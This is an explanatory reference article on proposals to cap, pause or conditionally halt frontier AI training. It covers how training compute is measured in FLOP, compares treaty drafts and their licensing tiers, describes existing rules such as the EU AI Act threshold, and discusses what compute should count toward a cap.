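# Global compute caps, moratoria and conditional halts on frontier AI training

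## Compute, training runs and three ways to limit them

Limits on frontier AI training are rules that would stop developers from training AI systems above a certain size or capability, either permanently, for a period, or once an agreed warning sign appears. The European Union's AI Act already uses a measure of computation to select models for closer scrutiny. Proposals for caps, moratoria and halts would forbid the training itself. Nearly all of them rely on measuring the amount of arithmetic used to make a model.

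### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability so far. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the network takes in trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each one from those before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence.

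Post-training comes next and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn during this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. The last stage is inference, which means running the trained model each time somebody uses it.

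Training needs far more hardware than inference, and most proposals for limits depend on that gap. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train, yet a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous model therefore has much more hardware to find and control before training ends than afterwards. The parameters of the biggest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which anyone can copy, and Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. For these reasons, the regime Barnett analyses restricts training but lets people keep using existing models. Barnett adds that the gap depends on present methods and could narrow, since "reasoning" models already gain ability by running for longer.

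### Why compute is the usual handle

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI that uses compute as an indirect proxy for risk. The plan, whose authors include a member of the campaign group PauseAI, argues that frontier training requires compute, that compute can be measured objectively, and that a limit on it takes effect before the worrying capability emerges. Regulators could instead target data, algorithms or the finished model's behaviour, but data and algorithms are easy to copy, and behaviour can be observed only once the model exists. The paper also argues that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures that nobody has foreseen.

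Chips are also physical objects, and a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The supply chain is even more concentrated. A small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, as Barnett notes, and a handful of suppliers provide the specialised memory and lithography machines needed to make them.

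Compute is a loose proxy for comparing individual models. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Pachocki has proposed using pretraining loss instead, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomes the idea but lists drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and pretraining loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds later. Most proposals for states still use compute.

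### Counting FLOP

One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication or one addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in a training run, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A law can limit either, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10^25 FLOP as a typical figure for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster.

An outsider can estimate training compute in two standard ways. One starts from the model:

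training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The network does roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about four more operations to work backwards and find out how each parameter should change.

Marin, an open research project, began training a model in September 2026. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model has 535 billion parameters, of which only 23 billion are active for any given token, and its training data contain 18 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count toward training compute, so the run takes 6 × (2.3 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13), or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who mistakenly used all 535 billion parameters would get 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the run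 broke a cap of 10^25.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, assume 40 per cent. NVIDIA's H100, the common unit in this field, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If a hypothetical cluster of 800 H100s runs for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is again about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP (800 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6). An inspector who knows both the model and the machines can check the estimate from one against the estimate from the other.

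Data centres mix chips of different makes and years, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, counting a chip twice as fast as an H100 as two. The conversion depends on the number format, because many chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Berg and Ho double their estimate to allow for this. Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. By November 2026, Epoch AI was ranking SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest site in the world. A Huawei centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

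Developers often keep private how much compute they used to train a model. Epoch AI then estimates it from the hardware and training time if it knows them, and otherwise from the cost of the run or even the model's benchmark scores, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*. These estimates usually cover only the final training run. Earlier experiments can use much more compute than that run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

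### The largest training run so far

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI's overview of its findings, as of 2026, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 24 times the 2.1 × 10^25 that Berg and Ho give for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, and 200 times the Marin run. The hypothetical cluster of 800 H100s would take about 50 years to match it. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

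The true record is probably higher by now. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A hundred thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would supply 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. NVIDIA's next generation of chips is more than twice as fast, so a run of the same length on as many of those would use more compute than Grok 4's. The LessWrong essay *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the biggest models of 2026. Governments and the public have to rely on such guesses, which makes it harder to set a cap relative to the frontier.

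### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

A fixed number of FLOP yields more capability every year because of algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. The improvement can come from better algorithms or, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* stresses, from better data. Barnett cites estimates of this progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and Epoch AI warns that a change in statistical assumptions can move some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become four times as efficient since that date, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* expects the largest runs to grow about 15-fold in raw FLOP between 2026 and 2028,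 and expects another factor of two from a design that uses a smaller share of the parameters for each token. Together these make effective compute grow 30-fold, or perhaps 20-fold if training data run short. A cap written in raw FLOP restrains the growth in training compute but not the gains in efficiency.

### Caps, moratoria and conditional halts

A compute cap is a legal ceiling on the training compute of any one model. If a treaty set the cap at 10^26 FLOP, a company could still train one model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP in March and another in June. Depending on its level, a cap can stop frontier development or only limit how far it goes. A cap of 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's compute, would rule out any repeat of the largest runs, while a cap of 10^28 would leave room for years of growth.

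A moratorium is a ban on a class of training for a fixed or indefinite period. For example, a hypothetical agreement might bar anyone from pretraining a new general-purpose language model between 1 January 2028 and the end of 2030. Companies could still sell access to their existing models. The ban would lapse on the last day unless the parties renewed it, whereas the cap has no end date.

A conditional halt is a stop agreed in advance that takes effect only if a stated condition, the trigger, is met. Suppose governments agree today that if any model completes a month of an AI researcher's work without help, in a test they have all accepted, they will all stop training runs above 10^25 FLOP within a week. Developers carry on as before until a model passes the test, so they have to stop only if the danger appears. But the halt depends on the test being good and on governments being able to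 act within a week.

In practice the three overlap. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a pause button that would temporarily halt training above a compute threshold, which makes it a moratorium that uses a numerical limit, as a cap does. The 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but gave no FLOP figure. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan summarises it, is for companies to adopt common limits one by one and to cross each only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a milestone. This is a cap with a relaxation condition, meaning that the limit rises once the condition is met, but companies would impose it on themselves.

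### The case for limits and the case against

Supporters of limits mainly fear that developers will build systems nobody can control, and that the loss of control will be permanent. They also fear misuse. Al Ramiah and colleagues name cyberattacks, mass disinformation and faster development of biological and chemical weapons. If such a model cannot be reliably contained once it exists, the time to act is before training. No company or country can easily act alone. A state that slows down by itself risks falling behind its rivals, as Barnett points out, so each may continue even if all would rather stop. An agreement with inspections lets each of them stop knowing that the others have stopped too. Barnett also argues that because chips spread and algorithms improve, governments that wait for certainty may lose the means to impose a limit.

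Opponents object that the same models could speed up medicine, science and economic growth, and that every year of delay deprives people of those benefits. A limit strict enough to work also requires somebody to decide who may train and to inspect everyone else's machines, which gives great power to a few governments and perhaps to the leading companies. Barnett favours preserving the option of restraint, but concedes that smuggled chips, stockpiles and military data centres closed to inspectors could each defeat it. He also concedes that states which distrust the monitoring might have to switch their chips off altogether, losing the benefits of inference as well. If one party cheated, a party that complied would have given up its lead for nothing. Many opponents also doubt the premise, because the feared catastrophes involve systems that do not yet exist, Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves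 call the failure modes poorly understood, and a count of FLOP measures how much arithmetic went into a model, not how dangerous the model is.

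## Published treaty proposals and their licensing tiers

Proposals published since 2023 differ by a factor of a thousand in how much compute they would let a developer use to train one model. They also differ over which states must join first, who may grant exceptions and what happens to a state that violates the treaty. Most proposals include a tier between unrestricted and prohibited training, in which a developer needs a licence or has to work under inspection.

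### Two drafts that would ban training at today's frontier

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete draft treaty of fourteen articles, with elements from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its parties would prohibit any AI system, civilian or military, that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. Human-level AI and superintelligence would be illegal at any level of compute.

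The ban covers possession and use as well as development, with no exemption for existing models. GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is about twenty times the limit, so a party would have to take it and every larger model out of service.

Any state may join, and the treaty takes effect sixty days after the second ratification, so two countries with no AI companies could bring it into force while the United States and China continued training. It creates no agency at the outset, but the parties promise to negotiate one in good faith. They meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold, which Miotti expects them to lower as methods improve. The treaty is weakest on breaches, for which it lists no penalties. A party that suspects a violation reports it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. Parties settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful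 means.

*Taking control* (2023), a companion paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, starts with national law. The US and the UK would lead by adopting national caps, and the first country to put the whole regime in place would draft the treaty. A Multinational AGI Consortium would then enforce the global limit. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans at a wide variety of intellectual tasks.)

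The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025 it published a much more detailed agreement, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 covers its fifteen articles. The US and China would sign first, because they lead the field, and other countries would join later. The agreement would ban superintelligence, any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. It would also restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train. People could keep using existing models, but owners would have to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025) in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

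An Executive Council, initially made up of the US and China, governs by unanimous consensus. It oversees a Coalition Technical Body that tracks chips, monitors training and updates the definitions. The body's Director-General can change a threshold alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The US and China might accept this arrangement more readily than a worldwide vote because each can block the other's proposals, but every other country would have to follow limits it can't vote on.

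MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. It suggests starting with a joint US-Chinese pledge not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, while each country starts to track its own chips. The two countries would then notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after that.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has the same three thresholds but different institutions. An International Superintelligence Agency carries out the inspections, and every party has one vote in its general conference. A fifteen-member Executive Council sits above the agency's staff. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats, and the parties elect the other ten, taking regional balance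 into account.

### A higher ceiling, or none fixed in advance

Two other proposals put the ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) both prohibit training above that level and require a licence from 10^25 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals. Under both, a developer would need an authority's approval before training started, and kill switches in the hardware could stop a run that broke the rules. *A Narrow Path* also requires a new licence when a developer's changes make a model more capable. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would fall in the licensed tier of both proposals. The largest models of 2026 may already exceed the ceiling, if the guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is right.

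Both proposals also limit processing speed, and in *A Narrow Path* this limit is much tighter than the one on total compute. It prohibits clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. The single site where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra has over ten times that many GPUs. A cluster at the limit would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, even if no chip ever sat idle. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the limit at 10^20 FLOP/s, which would allow a cluster to reach 10^27 FLOP in under four months. Koopmanschap and Barten find that *A Narrow Path* includes satellite, aerial and electricity monitoring for enforcement, but that *Keep the Future Human* has no measure for finding hidden chips.

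*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield and colleagues, recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with a compute threshold that triggers oversight instead of a ban. Above the threshold, developers would submit to audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. States would commit to less at signing than they would under a ban, but the treaty's effectiveness would depend on whether the institutes can recognise danger in time and whether governments let them act on it.

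The Compute Pause Button, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, also leaves the compute threshold open and focuses on mechanisms for halting training. It does not name founding members, but the plan relies on chip-producing places, including the US, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. An international body would keep a registry of chip production and inspect suppliers, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A panel of experts would revise the threshold as methods improve.

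Under this plan, licensing can be built into the chips. Each licence lets a chip perform a set number of FLOP, after which the chip shuts down or slows severely until the authority issues another. In normal times the authority could renew licences automatically. In a pause it would stop renewing them, and chips worldwide would shut down or slow severely as they reached their limits, even in data centres with no internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add such licences to existing chips through a firmware update, but concede that well-resourced actors might tamper with them. Hardware that resists tampering would take longer to develop.

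The Pause Button's penalties fall mainly on companies. A chipmaker that exceeds its production quota could be fined, lose its manufacturing licence or have its suppliers barred from selling it essential equipment. A cloud provider that rents out large clusters without checking its customers could face fines, bans or prosecution. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for failing to vet its customers.

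### The thresholds side by side

| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | No numerical limit |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |
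| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) | No fixed number | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |
| MIRI's draft (2025) | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Their comparison also lists 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit for the Pause Button, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that figure only as one often cited in regulatory proposals, and say that crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. The "Miotti" entry in the comparison refers to *A Narrow Path*, not the 2023 treaty. Miotti has therefore endorsed ceilings of both 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

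The same FLOP threshold can represent different amounts of computation in different treaties. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. The MIRI draft counts operations both as 16-bit equivalents and as the chip performed them, then uses the higher total.

### Three training runs under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft sorts new models into three tiers by training compute. A university department training a model with 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens would use about 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which monitoring begins, so it would not need approval or have to report the run. Sixteen H100s, the most it could own without declaring them, would finish the run in under two days at 40 per cent utilisation. With 32 H100s, the run would still be exempt, but the chips would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors check how they are used.

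Suppose a start-up plans a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens. Training it takes about 10^23 FLOP, which falls in the middle tier, between 10^22 and 10^24. The start-up's government must report the run to the Coalition Technical Body in advance, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Technical Body staff examine the data under supervision and may not take copies away. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the site and check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Training may begin once both have agreed in writing. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would complete the run in about three days, so a check made after training started would often be too late.

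During the run, the Technical Body can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. It may also test the finished model. The results help it judge whether the 10^22 and 10^24 thresholds are still low enough, because a surprisingly capable model in the middle tier would suggest that methods had improved.

The start-up would face a tighter limit if it wanted to improve a model that predates the agreement. The draft counts any further training of such a model as post-training, which it bans above 10^23 FLOP. The start-up could therefore use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model, with approval, but not to improve an old one. The limit is lower because many old models were already trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download some of them. A moderate amount of extra training could make one more capable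 than any new model the draft allows.

Suppose a large company plans to train a model with 140 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^25 FLOP. This is ten times the draft's ceiling, and the ordinary approval process cannot make it legal. A government that discovers such a run on its territory must halt and report it. The draft presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so exceeding a numerical limit can by itself bring the agreement's heaviest penalties. Under *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, the same run would fall at the very bottom of the licensed tier.

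### Who grants exceptions and who answers breaches

The MIRI draft lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exception can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default in the middle tier. The US and China can each veto an exception, but they do not have to vote for it.

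*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires a two-thirds majority of the Executive Council, ten votes out of fifteen, to grant an exception. The other thirteen members could grant one even if the US and China both objected. A developer in its middle tier may go ahead if the agency does not reply within thirty days, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. In the MIRI draft, the run cannot start until both inspectors have signed, so one country could delay the other's research by withholding a signature.

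If one party suspects another of a breach, the MIRI draft gives the accused five days to answer. The Executive Council can then investigate, and if it confirms a violation it can demand more monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware or call for sanctions. States may also take what the draft calls Protective Actions against anyone trying to build superintelligence, whether or not their country has signed. As a last resort, these include cyber operations and narrowly targeted military strikes on the facilities involved. The state that acts must explain its reasons publicly and stop once the activity has ended, and the Council reviews afterwards whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

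The unanimity rule weakens this procedure in the most important case, a suspected violation by the US or China. If the US suspected a secret Chinese training run, a short-notice inspection would need the consent of the full Council, including China. On a plain reading, either founding member could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. This proposal partly compensates by having both countries verify compliance independently through their own intelligence services, and by giving them all the Technical Body's information. But a state with intelligence evidence and no Council finding would be left with sanctions or force. The *Tentative Draft* instead lets a simple majority of the Council order an inspection, which removes the veto but may make the great powers less willing to sign.

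### Letting compute grow under audit

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, by contrast lets compute grow under joint audit first and pauses later. The company in the example above could go ahead with its run of 10^25 FLOP, and later with larger ones, provided the auditors could see what it was doing. Governments would give up much less at the beginning, and inspectors would gain experience before anyone had to rely on them to enforce a halt. The early stages of MIRI's path to adoption have some of the same appeal, since the US and China would exchange information about training before agreeing to limit it.

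The risk is that the pause would start from a more dangerous position, with better models already built. The world would also have more chips by then, so a state that broke the agreement could train a powerful model sooner, which is why Plan A's estimates of covert projects matter. The MIRI draft would stop before that point, while controlling training is still enough. It also warns that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so a pause planned for later might begin after the threshold it was meant to avoid. The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether auditors could give warning early enough, and whether governments that had profited from years of growth would still agree to stop.

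### Thresholds and licensing in existing law

The EU AI Act contains the best-known compute threshold now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission and may contest the classification. If the classification stands, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. As Al Ramiah and colleagues note, the Commission can update the threshold without full approval from the European Parliament.

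According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. The MIRI draft would have prohibited training any of them. The AI Act allows them all, provided their developers meet the extra duties. The Commission can fine a developer or restrict a model's access to the European market, but the Act sets no compute limit above which training is illegal. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, worked similarly, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

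The US government came closer to licensing in 2026 without passing a licensing law. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

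The episode showed that a government can take a frontier model off the market within days when it already has legal power over exports. But it had little to do with a compute cap, because officials intervened over the release of finished models, after the developers had used the compute. Anthropic could in principle have trained a larger model while the two models were unavailable. The government also acted case by case, and its measures bound only companies within its reach. Neither the American measures nor the AI Act would have stopped a developer from starting a run of 10^27 FLOP.

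## What counts against a cap and how high to set it

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is only meaningful if governments agree which FLOP to count. Developers build models in several stages, often with help from other models, so a rule that covers only the main stage can miss much of the compute. The most detailed official rule is the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which developers use to determine whether a model has passed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the annex, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

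*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, uses a narrower test. It counts computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material tailored to that model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of the MIRI draft, defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters.

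### Pretraining and post-training

All three count pretraining, and until recently counting pretraining alone would have been almost enough. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3 405B, a large open model from Meta, took about 1 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before it answers, post-training took about 20 per cent of the compute. A cap on pretraining alone would leave post-training compute unlimited.

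Reinforcement learning also uses computation to generate the attempts the model learns from. Generating each token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes another 6. Generation can account for a much larger share. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the games were tailored to the program's current state and would have been of little use to another program.

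Some fine-tuning is too slight to be worth tracking. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that the Hugging Face website alone hosts more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They propose that the US count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They derive this figure from a published scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute. Random variation in the data is about 1 per cent, so they take a 2 per cent fall in error as the smallest reliable sign of improvement. Under the formula, that fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4 per cent more, which they round up to 15.

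The weakness of this exemption is that one skill can improve sharply while average prediction error barely changes. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute, too little to count under the 15 per cent rule.

### Synthetic data and distillation

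Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. If a cap leaves out the compute used to generate this data, a developer can shift effort from training into preparing better data. The European Commission therefore counts that compute, even for samples the developer discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may not be able to distinguish it from other public text.

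Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate most synthetic data. Any developer can reuse such data, like text written by people, and an auditor would struggle to work out which model produced it. A developer who obtains the data through another company's online service may also not know how much compute was used. Erben and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the preamble to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. On a plain reading, the MIRI draft also leaves this compute out, since generating text does not change any parameters. But the draft restricts synthetic data generation in another way, by requiring training above 10^22 FLOP to use only approved methods, including methods of generating data.

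In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission does not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. Erben and colleagues also leave it out, because nobody can measure how much of that compute carries over to the student. This is a serious gap for a treaty, because the MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, many of which took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A teacher above the cap could therefore be used to train students that stay below it.

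Pistillo and Villalobos suggest multiplying a student model's training compute by up to ten, so that a student trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP might count as 2 × 10^24. The evidence for that multiplier is uneven. In one set of experiments, the best students matched ordinary models with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Other examples show students that took 10 or 50 times less compute than their teachers, but a student trained with less compute is not necessarily as capable as its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that none of these experiments were designed to measure the saving.

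### Merged models, later owners and failed experiments

Developers can also build one model out of several trained ones. If they merge the parameters, for example by averaging them, both the Commission and Erben and colleagues add up the compute, though Erben and colleagues count a shared starting model only once. The two differ over mixture-of-experts models, which keep the components separate and activate only some of them for each token. Suppose a company assembles one from ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would count 10^26 FLOP, while Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25, because the combined model may have access only to abilities that its components already have. They admit that a developer could exploit this by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. Adding up the compute of all the components prevents this, though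 it may overstate the model's capability.

Another problem arises when a company continues training a model it did not build. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had already passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. A company could have taken a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, added the same amount again and apparently stayed outside the law. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties if it adds more than a third of the original compute, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. That rule works for assigning duties, but a cap needs a running total that stays with the model when it changes hands. Otherwise, several companies could each add a quarter of the original compute without any of them crossing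 the threshold.

Failed and exploratory runs are the compute most often left out of a cap. The Commission excludes experiments that improve a model only through the lessons people draw from them, and Erben and colleagues exclude abandoned versions. A developer can therefore use several times the cap in compute to find a better method, then apply it in one run below the cap. Counting experiments would also cause problems, because one experiment may inform ten later models and careful testing would use up a developer's allowance. The MIRI draft treats a large search for the best training settings as a training run in itself if the search updates parameters, and relies on restrictions on research to cover other experiments.

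### Low-precision arithmetic and scattered runs

Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so treaty drafters have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as one operation or half of one. If it counts as half, a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can do twice as much training under the same cap. The Commission counts all operations equally. The MIRI draft takes the higher total, which also counts 8-bit operations in full but counts 32-bit operations double. Equal counting fits the evidence better, since Erben and colleagues find that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well whether the training uses 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic.

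They are less convincing on models that use one-bit numbers. They suggest that the usual formula for these models' training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, might shrink to 0.16 × parameters × tokens. But they derive the smaller figure from how much energy the operations use, not how many operations there are. A regulator who accepted it would let a developer train about 38 times as much under the same cap.

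A training run can also be spread over several data centres or many months. Under the Commission's method, developers calculate the compute for each period and add up the results. A cap must also cover the total across sites, because each cloud company sees only the work on its own machines. If the count restarted with every new version of a model, a developer could exceed the cap through a series of updates that each stayed below it. A final treaty would have to settle whether successive runs on one model count towards a single total, which the MIRI draft's definitions leave open.

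### One model on both sides of a cap

Suppose a company trains a model with 20 billion parameters under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. It pretrains the model on 7 trillion tokens, half a trillion of which are synthetic. To produce the synthetic tokens, the company had an older model with 100 billion parameters generate 2 trillion tokens and kept the best quarter. In reinforcement learning, the new model then generates 1.25 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on all of them.

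| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (7 × 10^12) | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × (2 × 10^10) × (1.25 × 10^12) | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| **All three** | | **1.44 × 10^24** |

The model is legal under a narrow rule that counts only pretraining, which gives 8.4 × 10^23, but not under a broad rule like the Commission's, which gives 1.44 × 10^24. If the broad rule also counted the older model's own training, say on 15 trillion tokens, that would add 9 × 10^24 and bring the total to about ten times the cap.

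Erben and colleagues' test leaves out the synthetic data and gives 1.04 × 10^24, just over the cap. But they would also let developers omit minor operations from their detailed accounts if these make up less than 20 per cent of the total and the regulator has not asked about them. Reinforcement learning makes up 19 per cent here, so the company could omit it and bring the model back under the cap.

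Errors in measuring compute also matter near a cap. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that estimates based on hardware and on parameters differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They regard such errors as tolerable because thresholds usually differ by factors of ten. That is reasonable when crossing a threshold only brings closer scrutiny. But under a ban, companies have an incentive to train right up to the limit, so many models would fall within the margin of error.

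### Three ways to choose the number

One way to set a cap is to find the smallest model that testers judge dangerous and go below it. This ties the cap to the harm, but it requires somebody to build the dangerous model first and testers to recognise it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose adjusting a compute threshold using broad capability tests, with a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

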